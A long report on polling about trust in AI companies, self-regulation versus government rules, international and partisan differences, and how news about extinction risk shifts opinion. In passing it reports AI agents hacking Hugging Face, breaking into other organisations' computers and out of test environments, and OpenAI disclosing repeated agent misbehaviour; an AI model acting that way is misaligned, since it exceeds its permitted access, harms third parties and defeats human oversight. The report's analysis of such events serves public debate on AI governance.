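In August 2024, 59% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55% of AI experts gave the same answer. Similar shares, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

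Among the experts, 60% of those at colleges and universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The two groups had similar views of the government. Experts in business may know about safety work that outsiders don't see, or they may not want to think badly of their employers. People who distrust the industry may also avoid working in it.

Pew asked both questions again in February 2026, in a survey of 5,119 adults that Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Americans and AI 2026*. The full answers come from the results that Pew Research Center (2026) published with that report.

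| Confidence | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Quite a bit | 6% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Some | 24% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Not too much | 39% | 38% | 41% | 41% |
| None | 20% | 21% | 21% | 26% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

In 2026, a third of Americans had at least some confidence in companies, compared with a quarter for the government. Distrust of the government rose to 67%, entirely because more people had no confidence in it at all.

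Overall distrust of companies stayed at 59% because opposite shifts in the two parties offset each other. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that distrust fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second, so some Democrats may have come to see the companies as allies of a president they oppose.

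Neither question was about self-regulation. Someone can trust a company to build a good product and still object to it setting its own limits. An August 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute did ask about this, and 82% of voters said they did not trust tech executives to self-regulate, according to a list of polls compiled by Public Citizen, an American consumer group. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. People may judge executives more harshly than companies, so the difference between that 74% and Pew's 59% is not evidence that distrust grew during 2026.

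General cynicism about business only partly explains why people distrust self-regulation. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI tenth for distrust among the 198 categories that the polling firm Morning Consult tracks, after adjusting for how well known each one is. British opinion looks similar, though the evidence is thinner. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

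### Measured reasons and guesses

In June 2026, Verasight asked US adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% said they served both equally. The other 33% did not know enough to say. Nearly two-thirds of those with a view therefore thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. However, that answer option also mentioned companies shaping regulation in their favour, which may have suggested the motive to people who had not thought of it.

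The Gallup survey by Vigers and Lall offers indirect evidence that people dislike companies judging their own safety. Half as many people wanted each company to test its own systems as wanted independent experts to do it. Companies know their systems better than any outsider, so most people who prefer outsiders are probably worried about companies' honesty rather than their skill.

Two other common explanations, that companies profit from speed and that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down, come mainly from analysts and have much less support in polls. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions by AI developers and says the American people bear the consequences. Many Americans might agree with him, but no pollster seems to have asked whether competition is why they distrust the companies.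 Their support for safety standards that slow development shows what they want companies to do, but not why they think companies won't do it.

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who commented on the Quinnipiac results, offers another guess, linking distrust of AI's leaders to a belief that AI does ordinary people more harm than good. She concludes that the industry has to give people a reason to welcome AI. If she is right, cheaper electricity or secure jobs might increase trust more than better safety rules would.

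Secrecy may also contribute to the distrust. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* compares public concern about AI safety and oversight with what 1,002 of the largest US companies disclose on those subjects, and finds a wide gap. But most of those companies use AI rather than build it, and few people read corporate disclosures. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted the law to make AI companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. People clearly value openness, but this doesn't prove that secrecy caused their distrust.

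### What companies have promised

AI companies regulate themselves mainly through safety frameworks, voluntary commitments and shared testing. A safety framework is a document in which a company explains which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In shared testing, a company lets outsiders, such as a government laboratory, examine a model before release.

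AI companies have made several joint promises to the White House. Seven of them, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted safeguards in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists what they agreed to. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) summarises a June 2026 executive order that added a request for testing. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a further accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

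| Arrangement | What companies promised, or what the government requested | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | To share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and help outsiders report flaws | Third parties for some commitments |
| Executive order, June 2026 | To submit the most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release | The government, if the company agrees |
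| Joint commitment, September 2026 | To set up internal controls and a board committee that reviews reports on them | An outside auditor |

In 2023, O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that under the 2026 accord, each company will work with an "independent external auditor", and that the text allows for the steps to become law later. But the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores its auditor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way of enforcing it.

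Events in 2026 gave people some reasons to distrust self-regulation. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a public statement in November, according to The Next Web. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised months earlier about the security of its models.

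Fortune reported that OpenAI has also published cases of its agents misbehaving, 19 of them by mid-October. These cases can support either side of the debate over self-regulation, because they show that the company's controls failed repeatedly but also that a company will sometimes disclose embarrassing facts an outsider might never have found.

### Did these events change opinion?

No published poll appears to have asked the same question about trust in AI companies shortly before and after any of these events. Pew's second survey ended on 23 February, too early to measure their effect. Quinnipiac's poll came two months after the Hugging Face hack, but its published results include no earlier figure for trust in AI's leaders. It also ended two days before the September accord, so it can't measure the reaction to that.

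Quinnipiac did repeat two other questions from March. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's community rose from 65% to 72%. The September poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin on the change would be about 5 if the March poll was of similar size. The 7-point rise is therefore probably real, but electricity prices are a more obvious cause than fear of AI agents escaping control.

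Trust was also falling before the summer. Morning Consult's measure of trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined somewhat. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI, including how businesses use it, worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. A poll that found lower trust in September than in 2025 could just reflect this longer decline.

Many people may not have noticed the events. When Verasight asked in June whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to answer. Probably far fewer heard about a change to Anthropic's safety framework. The Hugging Face hack got more publicity, and repeating Pew's question now would be a simple way to look for an effect.

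### The case for self-regulation

Americans rate companies second only to governments in their ability to reduce extinction risk. AI companies' main advantage is knowledge. Their engineers watch a model throughout its training and can notice odd behaviour that an inspector with 30 days and a finished product might miss. Humans might also lose control of an AI system while it is still inside the company, before any required pre-release review has begun. Trump made a simpler version of this argument when he said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

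Knowledge reduces the danger only if someone acts on it. According to The New York Times, OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing and the models did not get proper security checks, even though staff had raised concerns. OpenAI therefore had the relevant knowledge but failed to prevent the hack. The law can use what companies know without leaving the decision to them, for example by requiring them to run tests and report the results.

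Companies can also act faster than legislatures. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of a congressional task force on AI, and that consensus had proved elusive. Meanwhile, the companies signed an accord after a White House lunch of nearly two hours. If Congress had written a list of safety tests into law in 2023, developers might still have to run them today, even if they were no longer informative for newer models.

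Companies can abandon promises just as quickly, as Anthropic did in February. Repealing a law takes another vote, which gives the public some warning. Legislators can also largely avoid outdated tests by putting a general duty in the law and leaving the details to a regulator, who can update them more often.

Self-regulation can also cross national borders more easily than law. A company can apply one safety policy to its laboratories and customers everywhere, while Congress has little power over a laboratory in another country and a treaty can take years to negotiate. This matters a great deal for extinction risk, because a system that escaped control in one country would endanger all the others.

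But a company's policy covers only that company, and all six that signed the September accord are American. A developer that doesn't sign can move faster and win customers from the signatories, which gives the signatories a reason to weaken their promises. A national law has a similar weakness, since foreign developers can ignore it. The argument about borders therefore supports international rules more than it supports self-regulation.

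Finally, the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned investors before its sale of shares that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to pay for accidents will try to avoid them even if nobody inspects it. This incentive works best when the harm is small relative to the company's value. No company can lose more than it is worth, so the fear of lawsuits is much too weak to prevent a disaster that kills millions, let alone everyone. The incentive also depends on courts and laws, so it supports liability as much as self-regulation.

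These arguments strongly support having companies do much of the safety work, but offer weaker support for letting them decide when that work is good enough. The public seems to make a similar distinction. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll wanted companies to run safety tests, but few wanted them to write and check their own standards.

### Wanting rules from a government you distrust

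Pew found that more people have confidence in companies than in the government, which can be consistent with the polls in which people choose the government over companies. Confidence in the government is a prediction about how well it will do the job, while a choice of regulator is about who should have the job. Someone who expects the government to regulate AI badly can still object to companies regulating themselves.

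Many Americans must both distrust the government as a regulator of AI and want it to regulate more. A Pew survey that began in February 2026 found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania, which began on the same day, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If both surveys represent the country, at least 32% (65 + 67 − 100) hold both views.

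Some people distrust the government on AI because they think it regulates too little. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who was frustrated that the president would let AI companies "do whatever they want". Someone like her would probably tell Pew that she had little confidence in the government. A politician would be wrong to read that answer as support for self-regulation, because she would want more regulation.

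Democrats' answers fit this interpretation, because they now distrust the government more than Republicans do but are no more open to company-led standards. The share of Democrats who distrust the government as an AI regulator rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 67% of Democrats chose government-led standards, compared with 61% of Republicans. People's confidence in the government depends partly on who is running it, but their view of whether it should set standards seems to be more stable.

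Distrust of the government may still affect which kind of regulator people will accept. In the August 2023 poll, 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to self-regulate, but only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI. Some of the voters who distrusted executives but did not support an agency probably wanted a different overseer, such as independent experts, or rules without a new agency.

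### Shared rules and co-regulation

The industry rules that people accept in Gallup's survey are mostly ones that companies share. Shared rules remove one problem with self-regulation, because a careful company no longer loses business to a careless one that has agreed to the same limits. They do little to ease the suspicion that companies act in their own interest, since companies could agree on rules that suit them all.

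Most people picked only one source of rules, so the 54% who wanted government rules and the 53% who wanted shared industry rules don't add up to a majority for co-regulation. Gallup reports that 97% of Americans wanted some kind of AI safety rules. With the 16% who would let each company write its own, the three answers add up to 123%. If each of those people chose at least one of the three, no more than 26% (123 − 97) can have chosen two or more.

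Co-regulation gets more support when survey questions mention it directly. It had the most support in the international survey of October 2022, but industry self-regulation was only 6 points behind, so some of that support comes from people who would accept almost any regulator. The preference for partnerships in Sargent and colleagues' survey is better evidence, because people had to choose. However, a partnership that runs an AI system may be no more willing than a company to restrain it.

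People are also more open to company rules in some settings, such as the workplace and Brazil in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Younger Americans are less likely to want government review of advanced models to be compulsory. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred a required review to a voluntary one, compared with 65% of all voters. Some of the other young voters were unsure, so fewer than half favoured a voluntary review.

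The September accord would become a form of co-regulation if Congress wrote its steps into law and gave a public authority the power to act on the auditors' findings. The companies would still design their own controls. No poll has tested that arrangement, but most Americans in the July 2023 Ipsos poll wanted Congress to do the same with the companies' earlier promises.

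## Do the preferences differ by country, party and expertise?

How strongly Americans want regulation depends partly on their party and experience with AI, but most Democrats, most Republicans and most heavy users of AI say the government has regulated AI too little. Preferences differ more by country. In some countries, people are about as willing to let companies write the rules as they are to let governments do it. Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, but most think AI developers should be held responsible for the technology's effects.

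### Forty-seven countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, offers the broadest comparison. Across 47 countries, 70% of respondents said AI needs regulation and 17% said it does not. They also judged five possible regulators separately.

| Who should regulate AI | Agree | Disagree | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 9% | 67 |
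| Industry, government and existing regulators together (co-regulation) | 71% | 12% | 59 |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 14% | 55 |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 18% | 47 |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 15% | 49 |

People rated each option separately, so they could favour all of them. At least 41% (76 + 65 − 100) agreed with both international law and regulation by industry. The questions were about particular applications of AI, not extinction.

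The ranking is fairly stable across countries. International law came first in most of them, with support ranging from 60% to 86%. In most countries, people also preferred national government or co-regulation to industry or a separate AI regulator. The researchers suggest that people want international law because AI companies operate across borders, and that reasoning would apply at least as strongly to extinction risk.

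Regulation by industry got much less support in Britain when YouGov asked about it in different words. 24% of Britons favoured industry self-regulation, while 61% favoured stricter government regulation of testing. YouGov asked after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which probably reduced support for self-regulation. The term "self-regulation" also suggests that nobody else is regulating, whereas someone can agree that industry should regulate AI and expect the government to do so too.

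The low position of the independent regulator is surprising, because independent experts usually come first in American polls. Checks by an independent third party also ranked last of eight safeguards in the 47 countries, where 74% said such checks would make them more willing to trust an AI system, compared with 84% for laws and policies on responsible use. Yet in a nine-country survey that the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published in 2023, between 59% (Japan) and 76% (Britain and Singapore) agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. People may want experts to examine AI without wanting a new agency for it. Many Americans also distrust both their government and the companies, which gives them more reason than most to look for an outsider.

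### India and China

India was the only one of the 47 countries where less than half of the public (48%) said AI needs regulation. Finland had the highest share, at 86%. Indians were also the most likely to call current safeguards adequate (73%, compared with 29% of Americans), so some may have answered that regulation isn't needed because they think enough of it exists.

In China, 69% called current safeguards adequate. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to say they knew of a law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, at 49%, against 17% across all 47 countries and 5% in the Czech Republic. They were the least concerned about AI's risks, although 67% had moderate or high concern. Some may have hesitated to criticise the authorities, as may also have happened in China in the seven-country experiment.

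Distrust of companies may lead Americans to choose government over companies, but it can hardly be the main reason people in China do. Over 90% of people in China had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with no more than 60% in the United States. Yet people in China preferred government-written rules more strongly than Americans did in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

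In the emerging economies, 84% of respondents had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies and 65% in their government, compared with 64% and 58% in the advanced economies. This might help explain why Brazilians and South Africans were more open to company-written rules, though people can be confident that a company will use AI well without wanting it to make the law.

People had the most confidence in universities and research institutions, at 85% in the advanced economies and 88% in the emerging ones. This is encouraging for safety research, because people who trust universities with AI may also trust them to study its dangers. But the question was about developing and using AI, and respondents did not have to say whether research should come before regulation.

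### Who wants stricter oversight in Germany and Spain?

In September 2023 Vesely and Kim surveyed 1,434 people in Spain and 1,430 in Germany. In each country, more than 60% supported "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research and about one in ten opposed it. Roughly a quarter had no preference.

In both countries, people were more likely to want strict oversight if they were older, avoided risks, were willing to share without expecting anything in return, or waited for others to try inventions first. In Germany, patient people also wanted more oversight. Education and income made no clear difference.

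Each of these traits has a small effect. Together, the traits and beliefs Vesely and Kim measured explained 10% of the variation in support in Spain and 13% in Germany. On a scale from 1 to 5, Germans under 30 averaged 3.49 and those over 60 averaged 4.03, so even the youngest group leaned towards stricter oversight.

People who expected AI to replace more workers in their own occupation were less supportive of oversight, although the effect was weak and only clear in Germany. If people wanted regulation mainly to protect their jobs, as is often assumed, they would have been more supportive. Vesely and Kim suggest that these workers may expect safety rules to make AI more trusted, so that employers adopt it sooner. The workers may also want laws about jobs and worry that safety will distract politicians from those laws.

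The studies can't show whether these traits affect how people rank the strategies, because they didn't offer respondents an alternative to stricter oversight. A cautious person might want more of everything, including safety research and public education.

### Democrats, Republicans and heavy users

The best American evidence comes from two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, one in February and March 2026 and the other in June and July. They covered 1,330 and 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel, and 1,241 people took part in both. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it less often.

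| Group | Government has done too little to regulate AI, Feb–Mar | Too little, June–July | Too much, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% | 8% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% | 8% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% | 9% |
| Heavy users | 60% | 63% | 6% |
| Light users | 70% | 70% | 8% |
| Non-users | 67% | 71% | 13% |

The overall rise from 65% to 68% could be chance, but the 22-point gap between the parties in the summer is well outside its margin of error of about 7 points. The gap arises mostly because 31% of Republicans and only 12% of Democrats thought the amount of regulation was about right. Republicans were hardly more likely than Democrats to say the government had done too much. The parties disagree about whether to add rules, but very few people in either want to remove them.

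Navigator Research found a smaller gap in October, when 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of big technology companies also crosses party lines.

The gap between the parties can disappear when a question proposes a specific policy. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, mandatory safety testing had the same support in both parties. The Program for Public Consultation briefed 1,202 adults in summer 2025 and showed them arguments for and against various proposals. Afterwards, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards an AI-related treaty. When people are asked whether the government has done enough, they may be judging the president as well as the policy.

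Partisan loyalty affects some answers about AI. In the spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight issues tested, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were at least 75 points. In both parties, more people wanted the federal government to take the lead than wanted the states to, by 57% to 15% among Democrats and 47% to 15% among Republicans. Many in both parties were unsure.

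In the summer, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who never used it. Yet the two groups were only 8 points apart on whether the government had done too little, and heavy users were the least likely to say it had done too much. Heavy users also hear more about AI than non-users, so they may be more aware of how few rules there are.

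Support is weaker only among the people most optimistic about AI. Of the 7% of adults who expected AI's effect to be "very positive" in the spring survey, 43% said the government had done too little and 53% said about the right amount.

Age has no consistent effect in the United States. In the full Annenberg results, people aged 18 to 29 were the most likely to say "too little" in the summer (74%), but in the spring it was people aged 65 or over (73%). These differences are small given samples of 200 to 300 people per age group. The results give no sign that young Americans are content with the current rules, even though young voters are less keen on compulsory government reviews.

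### Local officials

Some Democrats may say the government has done too little because they dislike the president at the time, but surveys of local officials under Joe Biden suggest that this is only part of the explanation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

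| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Democratic officials were more supportive of regulation when their party held the White House. Support rose in both parties, with the larger rise among Republicans, although the difference between the two rises could be due to chance.

Across both years, 80% of the officials supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining workers whose jobs AI might replace, and 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so about 340 people rated each one. Retraining's 4-point lead over safety regulation is therefore well within the margin of error.

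Retraining is the closest item to public education, but it prepares people for new jobs and doesn't address extinction risk. Its popularity shows that education can be about as popular as regulation when people see a practical use for it. The order was also similar in both parties. Republican officials scored about 0.6 points lower than Democratic officials on both retraining and safety regulation, on a scale from −2 to 2, after adjusting for other differences between officials.

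Between the two surveys, support for regulation in general rose sharply, but support for the specific policies did not clearly change. The officials seem to have become more willing to regulate AI without forming new views about how. Fifty-four percent said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Hatz and colleagues recommend training policymakers, which is another kind of education.

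### AI researchers

Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

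The 3.4% covers only answers classified as existential risk. Related concerns were counted separately: keeping AI under control or aligned with human values (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and people losing their agency to machines (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 12%, because one answer could fall into several categories. That would be more than any single category in the survey, but about half of the nearly 25% who mentioned some form of misuse or overuse. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% was the same in universities and in industry.

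Because the survey asked for only one worry, it also leaves out researchers who put extinction second. It is old for this subject too, since it came before reasoning models, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out, and two years before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems.

Only 7.6% of the invited researchers took part, and 77% of the participants worked in universities or research organisations. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the views of staff at the leading AI companies, who would have to carry out any self-regulation.

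The researchers' views on what should happen are only partly comparable with the public's:

| Subject | Researchers' view |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Two-thirds say the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects |
| Speed | 29% want AI developed as quickly as possible, and about 40% disagree |
| Industry | Most say it has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research |
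| Openness | Most want advanced AI models to be open source |

The first three answers are compatible with strong regulation, though researchers could also want responsibility to be enforced through the courts or professional norms. The fourth could conflict with strong regulation, because no regulator can withdraw a model once a company has published it for anyone to download. A rule letting the government halt a dangerous model would then be much harder to enforce.

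Researchers and the public may agree less about responsibility than they seem to, because "the people who create AI systems" could mean either companies or individual researchers and engineers. In a YouGov poll in Britain, 56% said that when an AI system breaks into other computers, the company that built and deployed it is most responsible, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the survey of researchers, also lists responsibility for the safe use of AI as a point of disagreement between researchers and the public.

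Researchers who expect very powerful AI don't necessarily want to slow its development. About half of the researchers (51%) thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. This group was more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), but also more likely to want development as fast as possible. Because so few named these worries, those who did are probably mostly different people from those who wanted the fastest development.

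Researchers may value public education more than the public does, but for different reasons. Among researchers, 5.4% said their main worry was that non-experts misunderstand AI, a larger share than named existential risk. One complained that people fail to recognise that current AI "is not intelligent", so a course designed by that researcher would probably try to calm fears of extinction.

The evidence on safety research is stronger but disputed. In a large 2023 survey, most AI researchers wanted more research on minimising AI's risks. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the woman who led that survey, goes further and reports that they all agreed on the need to prioritise such work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk and that asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe hides how uncertain they are. This criticism is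 fair for the probabilities but matters less for the question about funding priorities, because researchers only had to say what they wanted, without making a forecast.

### When does the order change?

Democrats and Republicans seem to support regulation to very different degrees but rank the strategies in the same order. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, clear majorities of both parties chose government-led standards over company-led ones. Both also supported mandatory testing a little more than a federal testing office, which puts regulation slightly ahead of research in each party. Heavy use of AI probably does not change the order either, but the Annenberg surveys did not ask users to compare regulation with anything else.

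Brazilians in the seven-country experiment narrowly preferred companies to government, reversing the usual order. The 47-country study may have missed other reversals, because participants rated their agreement with each option and never had to choose between them. The first places to look would be countries where people trust technology companies far more than their government.

Experts and the public differ more clearly in the reasons they give than in how they rank the strategies. Voters and AI experts both preferred international oversight in the 2024 comparison, and the experts Pew surveyed distrusted companies almost as much as the public did. If experts do rank the strategies differently, they most likely differ on research and education, since most researchers want more safety research and some worry that the public misunderstands AI. Testing this would require a survey that asks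 researchers and the public to rank all four strategies, using the same wording for both groups.

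## How firm are the preferences?

Most people who want binding rules on AI still want them after hearing the arguments against, and pollsters with very different sponsors find similar majorities. Support for a pause is much less firm because it depends on the alternative. It is also unclear how much people care about the subject. They readily call AI regulation urgent, but few rank AI among their main concerns, and extinction is one of the weakest reasons for them to act.

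### Jobs and children before extinction

The clearest test of which warnings move people is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and advocacy organisations. They wanted to know which messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

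The survey used maximum difference scaling, a repeated forced choice. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four random messages each time. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling, and a score near zero if the two balance. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, this held "across all demographics", but existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

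The scores are relative, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health theme's score, while the other two averaged about zero. Other messages about extinction might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

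The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

The test did not measure what people wanted done, and the message that gets the most attention may not build support for regulation. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not as a political question. Vesely and Kim's German respondents were, if anything, slightly less supportive of AI oversight when they expected AI to replace workers in their occupation. A campaign about jobs could therefore increase demand for training more than demand for rules on dangerous systems.

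### Have the events of 2026 changed this?

Nobody appears to have repeated the message test since AI agents broke out of test environments and Jacob Coxon's resignation set off a public argument about extinction. The polls show more concern, especially among liberals, but people can be concerned about AI without making it a priority, as two polls of registered voters taken shortly before those events show. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in late May that 40% thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% very urgent. Within about a week, The Argument's pollsters found that only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

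Both results can be true because a respondent can call any number of problems urgent but could name only two top issues.

Open questions give a better idea of what people think of without prompting. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 US adults spoke their answers to questions about AI into a microphone in March and April. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. Extinction was not among them. People brought up regulation without being offered it as an option, which suggests that support for it is more than a reaction to pollsters' lists.

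The events probably made extinction a stronger theme than it was in October 2025, at least among liberals. It is not known whether it has overtaken any other theme. News about rogue agents may also have strengthened the messages about weapons, which had worked best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

### What a news story or a talk can change

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested how news coverage affects people's views. In its first experiment, it surveyed 500 American and Dutch people recruited through Prolific, in ten groups of 50. Participants answered questions about human extinction, read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI, and answered the questions again. On average, 40% named AI for the first time or moved it up their list of likely causes of extinction. The share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item, and videos worked better than articles.

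A second round in April 2023 used seven items from outlets including CNN, The Economist and Fox News, again with 50 people each. Concern about AI rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news*. With groups this small, percentages for a single item have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the ranking of the outlets is unreliable.

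Respondents in this round also gave their views on a six-month pause in training systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* gives the average results.

| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI labs pause? | Yes | 24% | 39% |
| | Maybe | 37% | 34% |
| | No | 39% | 27% |
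| Should the government impose a moratorium if the labs do not pause quickly? | Yes | 22% | 35% |
| | Maybe | 34% | 34% |
| | No | 44% | 31% |

The news items raised support for a voluntary pause by 15 points and for a government moratorium by 13. They made people want more caution without making them favour government action over company action. The two questions aren't perfectly comparable, because the one about government assumed that the companies had already failed to act. The worried participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed a similar pattern.

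Even after the coverage, fewer than four in ten respondents said yes to either pause. The majority that the Observatory reports also includes people who answered "maybe".

The experiment also measured the effects of persuasion more than those of information. Two of the items had titles calling for a pause, and a third called for shutting AI down. Participants could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for, and there was no control group. A reader of the study pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory didn't test how long the effects lasted, though it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

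Hoes and Gilardi ran a stronger set of experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people from Prolific for three studies between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States and partly in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Each person answered only once, so they could not adjust their answers to match an expected change.

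Hoes and Gilardi mainly asked whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect did not appear in the larger third study. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted their tests because, with so many, a few results would probably have looked significant by chance.

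In all groups of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Stories about extinction therefore seem to give individuals another worry without displacing their existing ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, notes that the experiments do not show whether such stories shift funding or regulators' attention.

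The newest evidence comes from a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. A moderator then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event. Soares co-wrote the resulting paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

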